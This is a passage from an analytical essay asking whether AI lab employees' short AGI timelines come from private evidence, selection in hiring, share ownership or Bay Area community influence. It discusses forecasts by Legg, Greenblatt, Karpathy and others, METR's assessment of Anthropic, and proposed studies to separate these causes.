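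The share falls to 36% if believers are only five times as likely to join, and to 18% if they are only twice as likely. But the actual gap to explain is also much smaller than the one in this example. On the expert panel in February 2026, the median estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030 was 15% among computer scientists and 23% among AI experts. Suppose computer scientists' answers form a bell curve around 15%, with about two-thirds within 11 points, which roughly matches the panel's figures. If every extra 11 points made a person twice as likely to join a lab, those who joined would average about 23%. A fairly mild preference could therefore produce the whole difference, though nobody has measured how strong the preference is.

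Besides lab staff's remark to Field and colleagues about "deep believers", there is some direct evidence that labs and believers seek each other out. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and was its chief scientist, told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted. Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted recruits who were comfortable with it.

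An interview like that can also change the applicant's mind. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said conversations with Legg led her to worry about her children's future. The company never hired only enthusiasts. About 600 people, roughly a quarter of the staff, belonged to an AGI discussion group Legg had started. Some of the others may have had short timelines too, but most of them didn't care enough about AGI to join.

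### Forecasts made before the labs existed

Legg's forecast is older than DeepMind. At the end of 2009, the year before he helped found the company, he wrote in a blog post called *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the past ten years. After working out his probabilities more carefully, he still put the most likely year at 2025, with an average of 2028, and was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He told TIME that the idea went back to his time as a software engineer, when he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

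Frontier labs did not exist yet, so he based his reasons on public evidence. The fastest supercomputers had been improving exponentially for fifty years, so he thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. Neuroscientists had found that the brain learns partly by a kind of reinforcement learning, which he took as a hint about how to design an AGI. The hardest part was the cortex, and he guessed new kinds of neural network would be able to do what it does within about ten years.

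In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that most people with similar expertise would disagree, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90% confident. Legg replied that very few people followed all three of the relevant subjects: neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power. The few he had asked gave similar dates, but he conceded that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all three. In 2024, Aschenbrenner similarly claimed that a few hundred people could see what was coming. Anyone could read about the subjects Legg listed in 2009, so a small group can feel like insiders without having any private evidence.

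Legg made his prediction too early for inside access to have caused it, but it may still have been well founded. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, had both thought it was pretty crazy. In 2023 they changed their minds and predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years.

Legg's forecast has barely changed in more than a decade of seeing DeepMind's unpublished work. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he still gives even odds for 2028, though he now applies them to an AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people perform. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Perhaps progress went about as he expected, or perhaps he is attached to the date. In either case, someone who moves their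 forecast towards his because of what he has seen inside the company is mostly deferring to a view he formed outside it.

Legg is one person, and founders are the people most likely to have believed early. The best record for ordinary staff is Hao (2020). *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. They mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely, but half the lab bet that AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Two years later, Katja Grace's team surveyed published researchers, whose median estimate was 2060. The two groups answered different questions, so the 25-year difference is only a rough guide.

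These employees already had access to OpenAI's work, so the vote can't show what they believed before they joined. It does show that many lab staff had short timelines before ChatGPT, before reasoning models and before anyone measured AI speeding up research. Those developments may explain why some staff have since moved from 2035 to 2028, but not why half the lab already had a 2035 timeline.

Not everyone who joined was an early believer. Legg recalled in *DeepMind* (2022), the company's podcast, that people in the field used to roll their eyes at AGI and walk away, and that some of them applied for jobs at DeepMind years later. If they had come to believe in AGI by then, they did so on public evidence, because they did not yet have inside access. They may also have just wanted a good job, a motive that has grown stronger because joining a lab, which risked a researcher's reputation in 2012,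 can make them rich in 2026. Belief in AGI therefore probably has less influence on who joins, and recent recruits should have later timelines than early recruits had when they joined, unless public evidence has since moved everyone's timelines earlier.

### Shares, fundraising and status

By August 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a public offering that would value it at $2 trillion. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company had more than 2,500 employees and was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, excluding any shares. When SpaceX went public, about 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each.

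Investors pay these prices because they expect AI to do far more than it does now. A chief executive who persuades them that this will happen soon can raise more money. An engineer who owns $5 million of Anthropic shares, by contrast, would gain $500,000 from a 10% rise in the share price, but nothing they write in an anonymous survey will move the price. So they have almost no financial reason to misstate their forecast there. They may still enjoy believing that the shares will be worth a fortune, and people are less critical of arguments for what they want to be true.

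Paying staff in shares also selects for people who already expect AGI soon. Suppose a lab offers two engineers the same salary and $1 million each in shares. One expects AGI in three years and thinks the shares will be worth $5 million. The other thinks the industry is a bubble and the shares will be worth $300,000. The first is much more likely to accept. Shareholders hired this way had short timelines before they owned any shares, but an outsider might conclude that the shares had biased them.

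Anthropic's leaders worry about recruits who come for the money. Fore, citing Axios, writes that the company now asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate reported on an anonymous forum having answered that they would not be happy. The question favours people who think AI is dangerous enough to justify that sacrifice, most of whom expect very powerful AI. It also favours candidates who can guess the right answer, and some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

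Status and conscience could matter to people who care little about money. At a company founded to build AGI, an engineer who expects it in 2060 implies to colleagues that their work is less important than they think. Still, sceptics aren't excluded everywhere. Field and colleagues heard of some who join in discussions of AGI at work.

A short timeline also helps people justify working at a lab. If AGI is coming within a few years whatever they do, helping a careful company get there first can seem responsible. If it is decades away, the same work looks more like hastening a danger. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, described this reasoning at the company. He thought Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab, according to the summary in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026). Nobody has tested how much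 this reasoning affects forecasts. Any effect would be stronger among people who worry about safety, whereas we would expect greed to have more effect on those who don't.

### A request to be able to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of a real risk that once AI could do AI research, it would improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,171 later.

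The AI staff who signed a statement asking the US government to prepare to slow their industry down probably cared about more than their shares, but they risked very little by signing. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that they were asking for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. A slowdown that applied to everyone could also suit the leading companies, because their rivals would find it harder to catch up.

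The number of signatures is also weak evidence of what the average employee believes. The 1,171 signatories came from at least four large companies, and even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than half its staff. The statement gives no dates and attributes to the companies the belief that automated AI research could be close, so someone who saw a 20% chance of it within five years could sensibly have signed.

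Some of the personal comments are more informative, because selection can't easily explain them. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, had worked in AI for a decade and wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. People who joined because they expected such rapid progress would not have been surprised by it. But these are two people among more than a thousand, and comments were optional.

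### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave up more than the signatories did. He had spent three years researching pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that his post received more than 150 million views within two days.

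Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, noted that when AI companies talk about threats to humanity, sceptics suspect them of trying to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt, and his finances support his denial. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had some financial interest in the industry. But he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he argued that a temporary ban on improving AI models might eventually be necessary. Such a ban would lower the value of OpenAI's shares.

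His warning combines two claims, that AI will soon be extremely powerful and that this is dangerous. A company looking for investors gains from the first claim, but probably not from the second. Anthropic's prospectus is a good test of this because it is where the company has the most reason to appeal to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the core of the business plan was using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The company mentioned existential risk only briefly, and he thought it was playing the danger down considerably. If fear of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic would have emphasized it more. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made the same point as a joke, by drafting the risk factors that an honest prospectus might contain.

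Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, public statements from the labs understate how worried people there are. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there, as the company was preparing to sell shares. A company that used alarm purely as marketing might want its staff to agree publicly, but its lawyers and bankers would not.

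So the alarm is probably sincere, but it is weaker evidence about timelines than it seems. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone could arrive at 12% by assuming a 30% chance of sufficiently powerful AI within ten years and a 40% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives. That person would still think such AI is probably more than ten years away.

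Sincere people can also be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a critical reply to the Anthropic staff, Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, that hasn't happened. Coxon offered no private measurement that others could check. He wrote that "we have all witnessed" the progress in hacking and other fields, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His resignation is good evidence that money doesn't explain his beliefs, but it can't show whether he got them from what he saw or from the people he worked with.

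### How departures change the average

When people leave a lab, the average forecast among its staff can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, half of whom expect AGI by 2030. If 20 sceptics leave for universities and 5 believers resign in alarm, the believers' share rises from 50% to 60% (45 of the remaining 75). If instead 20 believers resign in alarm and 5 sceptics leave, it falls to 40%. In both cases, surveys of the whole staff before and after the departures would seem to show a change of opinion.

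Both sceptics and people alarmed by AI progress leave the labs. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic about language models, left Meta. At OpenAI, many of those who left were alarmed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. The Decoder reported that their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo said that these people had not coordinated but were "individually giving up". He believed they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. If so, their departures made the average timeline at OpenAI later, but only slightly, because about 14 people are a small share of the company. They could have changed opinion within the safety teams considerably.

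The public hears much more about staff who leave the labs alarmed than about those who leave doubting that AGI is near. An engineer who decides that AGI is far off and takes a job at a bank is unlikely to write a widely read post about it, so we can't tell from the well-known resignations whether departures have made lab staff's timelines shorter or longer overall.

### Data that could measure selection

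The most useful data would be forecasts that people made before they joined a lab. An outside organisation could ask every applicant, before the first interview, when they expect AI research to be automated, with "automated" precisely defined. It would have to keep the answers from the employer, since applicants would otherwise say what they thought the company wanted to hear. It would also need to follow the people who were rejected or turned the job down, to find out whether the companies or the applicants were doing the selecting. Then it would ask everyone again each year, including those who had left, and put the same question to a matching group of university researchers.

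Suppose, with invented numbers, that university researchers' median forecast for transformative AI is 2036, and that new recruits' median is 2032 on the day they apply to a lab. Two years later, the medians are 2035 and 2030, so the gap has grown from four years to five. Selection explains the original four years, because that gap existed before the recruits had seen anything inside the lab. Only the additional year could come from private evidence, the influence of colleagues or owning shares.

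No public data of this kind exist for lab staff. Even the best-known surveys of researchers mostly have new respondents each time. Only 45 of the 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, so it is hard to tell whether a shift in the results comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. If OpenAI kept the individual answers from its yearly votes, it could match them to the dates when people joined and left, and see whether newcomers already had short timelines or developed them after joining.

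The public offerings will also allow researchers to test whether owning shares affects forecasts. Staff usually have to wait some months after an offering before they can sell. Researchers could ask the same employees for their forecasts before and after selling is first allowed. If owning shares keeps timelines short, people who sell most of theirs should start to give later dates than colleagues who had few to begin with.

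## Comparing people who have access, people in the community and people with neither

Most lab staff have both inside access and like-minded friends, so their forecasts alone can't show which of the two shortens their timelines. Forecasts from people who have only one are more informative. For example, an independent forecaster in Berkeley may know dozens of lab employees without seeing their data, while a government tester in London may see unreleased models without living among people who expect AGI soon.

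| | In the San Francisco community | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sees private evidence | Most lab staff | Lab staff in other cities, Chinese lab staff, government testers |
| Doesn't see it | Independent Bay Area forecasters | Most academics and superforecasters |

If private evidence fully explained the difference in timelines, lab engineers who saw the same evidence would have the same short timelines wherever they lived, and an independent forecaster in Berkeley would expect AGI no sooner than a professor in Ohio. If the community fully explained it, the forecaster would agree with their friends at the labs, and a lab engineer living abroad, outside the community, would agree with the professor. If both matter, people with both access and community ties should have the earliest dates, and people with neither should have the latest.

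Recruitment and pay complicate these predictions. Someone who moved to Berkeley because they already expected AGI soon would forecast an early date whatever their new friends thought. Lab staff in every city may own shares in their company, so if owning shares leads people to expect AGI sooner, that will look like an effect of access.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four groups have these median dates for automated AI research:

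| | In the community | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2029 | 2034 |
| No access | 2031 | 2040 |

San Francisco lab staff, who have access and belong to the community, expect automated AI research in 2029. People in the community without access expect it in 2031, people with access outside the community expect it in 2034, and people with neither access nor friends in the community expect it in 2040. Belonging to the community therefore brings the date forward by five years among people with access and nine among people without. A researcher who compared San Francisco lab staff with their Bay Area friends would attribute two years of the 11-year gap to access, while one who compared lab staff abroad with professors would attribute six.

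Gossip could cause this difference. Suppose that knowing all the private evidence moves a person's forecast six years earlier, and that the community's opinions move it another five years earlier. Bay Area outsiders have no official access, but they hear about two-thirds of the private evidence from friends. Their friends' opinions move their forecast from 2040 to 2035, and the leaked evidence moves it to 2031. Joining a lab gives them the remaining third of the evidence, which moves it to 2029. Evidence then accounts for six of the 11 years, but the easiest comparison, between lab staff and Bay Area outsiders, attributes only two years to it.

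The same numbers could arise without gossip. Counting from 2026, people with neither expect to wait 14 years, people with access alone 8, people in the community alone 5, and people with both 3. Access shortens the wait by six years outside the community and two years inside it, but the proportions are similar, at 43% and 40%. Someone who expects to wait only five years can't shorten the wait by six. To test whether gossip is the cause, researchers could ask Bay Area forecasters how many lab employees they talk to. If it is, those who talk to the most should already have dates closest to the labs' and should change their forecasts least after joining a lab.

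### Bay Area forecasters without access

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has published his forecasts in enough detail for others to follow his reasoning. At the start of 2025, he estimated a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August 2025, he lowered these estimates to 15% and 45% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

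He had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might by then have produced models able to complete tasks that take a person eight hours, but it hadn't. The length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about every 185 days in 2024, but the speedup could have come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days from then on. At that rate, it would take four more years for models to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, the point at which he thought AI might start to speed up research substantially.

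By March 2026 Greenblatt had reversed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. In his own experiments, he gave AI agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of the work. On a hard AI research task they made only about a week's progress, because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

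He identified a mistake in his earlier forecast. He had expected models to handle software tasks with easily checked results that were about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the figure now looked like about 20 times. He also gave a median of early 2031 for "AI R&D parity", the point at which a leading company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. Ajeya Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030.

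Greenblatt's forecasts moved in both directions while his employer and social circle stayed the same, and he gave reasons that outsiders can check. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he simply absorbed a belief in short timelines from the people around him. But the community's mood moved in the same directions. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how pessimistic people had become by October 2025 and how excited they were after programmers tried Opus 4.5 that December. It adds that since 2021 the mood has swung somewhat independently of the technology. Greenblatt lengthened his timeline two months before that low point and mostly shortened it in February, two months after the excitement began. Since he changed his forecast before the community's mood shifted in one case and after it in the other, the timing gives little sign that he was following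 other people's views. Everyone was also using the same new models, so shared evidence could have moved them all.

Greenblatt hasn't simply adopted the labs' dates either. In November 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that events would clearly prove the company wrong by the middle of 2027. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had made staff about four times as productive. Greenblatt considered one straightforward reading of this figure, that Anthropic would do just as well if every technical employee lost their AI tools but worked four times as fast. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timeline if that were true, and that the labs should produce better estimates.

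Jack Clark has access as a co-founder of Anthropic. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes Clark's May 2026 forecast of at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. That is more than twice the chance Greenblatt had given a similar event two months earlier. Clark's median date falls before the end of 2028, at least two years before Greenblatt's median of early 2031 for a somewhat easier milestone.

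If insular culture were the only cause, we would not expect such a gap between members of the same community. But it isn't clear that access caused the gap. Clark wrote that he reached his view by looking at "publicly available information". He is also a founder, not an ordinary employee, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the two forecasts.

### When some of the private evidence came out

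METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 gave people in the Bay Area outside the labs part of what lab staff already knew, and several of them soon moved their forecasts closer to the labs'. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier.

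Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasoned from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Progress depends on the computing power used for training as well as on better methods, so if AI has doubled the overall pace by improving methods alone, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. She estimated that they were improving two to three times as fast.

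Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Doubling or tripling the pace of methods would therefore require speeding up labour four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her rough estimate to ten, as if everyone at Anthropic did ten days' work each day. Anthropic staff had informally reported a similar figure of twelve, though METR had earlier warned that people are bad at judging such speed-ups.

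These reactions support the insider-knowledge explanation, but Anthropic's redactions meant that readers had to take much of METR's case on trust. METR is in Berkeley, as Brinsa notes, and many of the people who changed their forecasts know its staff. They had doubted the labs, and may have believed METR because it is independent of the companies or because it belongs to their own community. If professors elsewhere read the same report and moved their dates as far as the Bay Area forecasters did, that would show the evidence persuades even people who don't know METR's staff.

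### People with neither

The best-known group that mostly has neither access nor friends in the community is the published AI researchers Katja Grace's team surveyed in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and a 10% chance by 2043. Greenblatt's most cautious estimate was a 45% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2033. On this question he was much closer to Clark than to the published researchers.

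If these forecasts were typical, the community would matter more than access. But the survey came two years before Greenblatt's forecast, and researchers' dates were moving quickly. A comparison between forecasting groups also suggests that another factor is at work, because three of them have answered with the same definition of AGI:

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
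| Superforecasters in a large tournament | 2022 | Late 2040s |
| Samotsvety, superforecasters who had studied AI closely | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2029 |

People could join any of these groups without lab access or a home in San Francisco. Yet Samotsvety expected AGI almost two decades sooner than the other superforecasters, who had answered only a year earlier. ChatGPT came out in between, so differences between the groups' members can't explain the whole gap. Still, it seems likely that people who spend a lot of time on AI expect AGI sooner, either because studying the subject persuades them or because people who already find AGI plausible choose to study it. Bay Area forecasters spend far more time on AI than most superforecasters do, so a comparison that ignored this would mistake the effect of studying AI for the influence of their friends.

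People can also join the community online. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo. Where people live is a poor measure of membership, because someone in Toronto who reads the same forums as researchers in Berkeley may share more of their assumptions than someone in San Francisco who doesn't.

### Access outside the community

Chief executives' statements allow a rough comparison between cities. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, whose company, Google DeepMind, is based in London, gave a later date for AGI than Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in San Francisco. All three could see their own company's unreleased models. Alberto also suggests that Google DeepMind emphasizes automating AI research less than the other two companies do.

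This is what we would expect if being in San Francisco shortened people's timelines, but three executives are too few to show it, and they defined AGI differently. Hassabis also has less need to impress outside investors, because Google's other businesses can pay for his research. His co-founder Shane Legg has long had a short timeline, so people at a London lab can also have short timelines.

Chinese lab staff would make a larger and more distant group. Their labs' culture may be very different, if the professor in China who spoke to Field and colleagues was right that companies there care mainly about profitable applications. But engineers at DeepSeek see different experiments from engineers at Anthropic. If a DeepSeek engineer expected automated AI research in 2036, the reason could be distance from San Francisco, or that DeepSeek had less computing power and less impressive internal results.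 Interviewers would learn more by asking separately when any company in the world would automate AI research and when the engineer's own company would.

Government testers aren't paid in lab shares, so that incentive can't explain their timelines. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, according to a letter to Parliament from the company's head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026). A tester there who had never worked at a lab would be a good example of someone with access but few ties to San Francisco.

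Testers probably see only part of the private evidence, however. They may learn months before the public that a new model can break into a well-defended network, but they don't learn from this which training methods have failed or how much the company's research has sped up, which matter more for a timeline. If government testers expected transformative AI later than lab staff did, it could be because they knew less, rather than because they moved in different social circles.

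The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade could have provided a better test if it had seen METR's full report. Its members had no stake in a lab and few friends there, and they could have said whether the private evidence persuaded them. After METR published its report, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White replied on 4 December 2026 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

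### Outside evaluators as a test

Evaluators who work inside a lab for a few weeks can show how access affects people whose employer and friends stay the same. METR's assessors did this at Anthropic in 2026. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so they saw less than many employees do.

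They largely agreed with Anthropic, and where they differed, they thought it had understated the acceleration. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the company's August risk report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

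In May, METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is therefore good evidence that it wasn't flattering the company, but weaker evidence that someone who doubted short timelines would have read the data the same way. Brinsa reports that most but not all of the assessors shared the main conclusion. According to Lorica, the estimated speed-up also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the test scores.

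METR's assessment measured the pace of progress, not how access changed the assessors' own timelines. METR could measure that change with little effort. Before the next assessment, every employee could write down when they expect AI research to be automated. The assessors would then go into the lab while their colleagues stayed at METR, and everyone would give a new date before the assessors discussed what they had seen. If the assessors' median moved two years earlier and their colleagues' didn't change, access would have shortened timelines by about two years for people who already belonged to the community.

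In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. These arrangements will create more opportunities to collect forecasts from people with such access. The forecasts would be even more useful if some evaluators came from universities or forecasting groups with no ties to the Bay Area, because so few people now have access without belonging to the community.

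### People who joined or left

Andrej Karpathy was on OpenAI's founding team, left for Tesla in 2017, returned about six years later and left again in 2024. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years to build agents that a company could employ like an intern. He said the agents of the time couldn't remember what people told them, were bad at using computers and lacked intelligence in other ways. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. He based the ten-year figure on intuition, after about 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out.

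Either explanation can account for such a late date. Karpathy had been outside the labs for more than a year, so his private information was old, and he was free of the pressure that he later said labs put on what their staff can say. Publicly available tools changed his mind about agents, a change Alberto traces through Karpathy's posts. On 26 December 2025 Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and in February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. In March he left an agent running for about two days to improve the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped.

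Later that month, Karpathy said that the judgement of people outside the frontier labs would start to drift because they couldn't see what was coming. He admitted he was nervous about no longer being at the forefront (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). On 19 May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*).

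Simply comparing Karpathy's timelines from before and after he joined Anthropic would be a misleading way to measure the effect of access. Suppose that in 2027 he says he expects AGI in 2029. Someone who compared this with his interview with Patel could conclude that working at Anthropic had shortened his timeline by about six years, although his opinion of agents had changed five months before he arrived. His growing belief that AI could automate research may well be part of why he joined. Alberto thinks that lab staff already expected agents to improve while Karpathy was still dismissing them. If so, access would have let Karpathy foresee the improvement some months earlier, but Alberto offers no forecasts from lab staff to support this.

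Daniel Kokotajlo kept his short timeline after leaving OpenAI and, with Lifland and colleagues, moved it even earlier in November 2026. If daily contact with believers at OpenAI had been keeping his timeline short, we would expect it to have lengthened once he left. But this is a weak test, because he stayed in the wider community and his work now consists largely of forecasting AI.

Christiano is another former OpenAI researcher with a very short timeline. Field and colleagues interviewed four former lab employees and found that their views were mixed. So leaving a lab doesn't reliably make people more sceptical.

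### Why the comparison is unreliable

Some private information reaches people outside the labs, so the line between people with and without access isn't sharp. When Greenblatt shortened his timeline in March 2026, he relied partly on results that METR and Epoch AI had not yet released. Well-connected forecasters like him know more than a typical outsider, so comparing them with lab staff understates the value of access, as in the worked example.

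Confidentiality agreements can also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a forecast depends on private evidence or on colleagues' opinions. An Anthropic employee can say "2028" but may not be able to explain which internal result led to that date. People who join a lab may also stop discussing their forecasts in public when researchers would most like to hear from them. Karpathy, who likes to share his work, gave up some of his freedom to do so when he joined Anthropic.

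Selection affects who moves to Berkeley as well as who joins the labs, so researchers would also need to know what each person believed beforehand.

Even without these problems, a handful of well-known people would be too few to reveal a difference of a few years. Suppose that individual forecasts within each group typically differ from the group's average by eight years. A survey would then need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-year difference between lab staff and Bay Area outsiders. The forecasters named here number fewer than a dozen, and they answered different questions in different months.

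### A better study

The best way to measure the value of private evidence would be to give it to people chosen at random. Researchers could recruit professors and superforecasters with few ties to the labs, along with independent forecasters from the Bay Area. Everyone would first forecast when AI research will be automated, using the same precise definition. A randomly chosen half of each group would then spend a day with a lab's confidential data under a secrecy agreement. The other half would spend a day on the best public evidence, because a day of hard thinking about AI could change a person's forecast by itself. Everyone would forecast the date again before talking to anyone else.

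An outside evaluator such as METR would have to choose the data, because a lab that picked its own could show the breakthroughs and leave out the failures. The participants' reasons would stay secret, but the researchers could publish everyone's forecast dates without revealing anything about the models.

If the briefed professors' forecasts moved from 2040 to 2034 and the others' stayed at 2040, the private evidence would account for a six-year shift among people outside the community. If the professors' forecasts barely changed while the Bay Area forecasters' changed a lot, it would seem that only people who already shared certain assumptions found the data persuasive. It would then be worth asking both groups what those assumptions were.

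Such a study doesn't need to be large, because it compares each person's forecast with their own earlier one. If individual changes typically vary by about five years, 11 briefed professors and 11 unbriefed ones would give an 80% chance of detecting a six-year effect. Detecting a two-year effect among Bay Area forecasters would take about 100 people in each group. Anthropic's reply to Parliament suggests that a lab would be reluctant to brief that many people, but a dozen professors is not many more than the number of evaluators labs already let in.

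Researchers could approximate assigning people new friends by using a lottery to decide who moves to Berkeley. Research programmes that bring young scientists there often have more good applicants than places. A programme could choose at random among equally qualified applicants and offer the others the same training and funding in another city. Before starting and again a year later, both groups would estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Neither group would have lab access, so if the Berkeley group's timelines shortened more, the difference would come from living there. The organisers would also have to ask what participants had heard from lab staff, since some of the effect could come from private evidence passed on by friends.

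## Whether lab staff change their minds first, and whether they turn out right

Nobody has run these experiments, but many forecasters have published dated forecasts, and the order in which they changed their minds is evidence of why. If lab staff rely on private evidence, they should revise their timelines while a result is still secret, and outsiders should follow once it is public. If they take their views from their community, they should revise when opinion there changes, even if no lab has learned anything new.

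### The timing test

Suppose a lab makes an important discovery in January and publishes it in July. Each cause would then produce a different order:

| What drives timelines | Lab staff revise | Friends without access revise | Professors elsewhere revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | January | July | July |
| Public evidence | July | July | July |
| The community's mood | When the talk changes | When the talk changes | Little, if at all |

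The size of the revisions matters too. If the secret explained the whole gap, outsiders should move their dates in July to match the ones staff have held since January, and staff shouldn't move theirs again. If the gap is just as wide after publication, something else was causing it. Leaks make the test less clear, because friends of staff who hear about the discovery in March and revise their dates will seem to be following a mood.

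The labs don't publish their staff's forecasts, and OpenAI's yearly votes on AGI, which could be used instead, are private. For most discoveries, we know roughly when staff could have learned of them and when outsiders did, but we know very little about what staff expected in between.

### Reasoning models, the Mathematical Olympiad and Mythos

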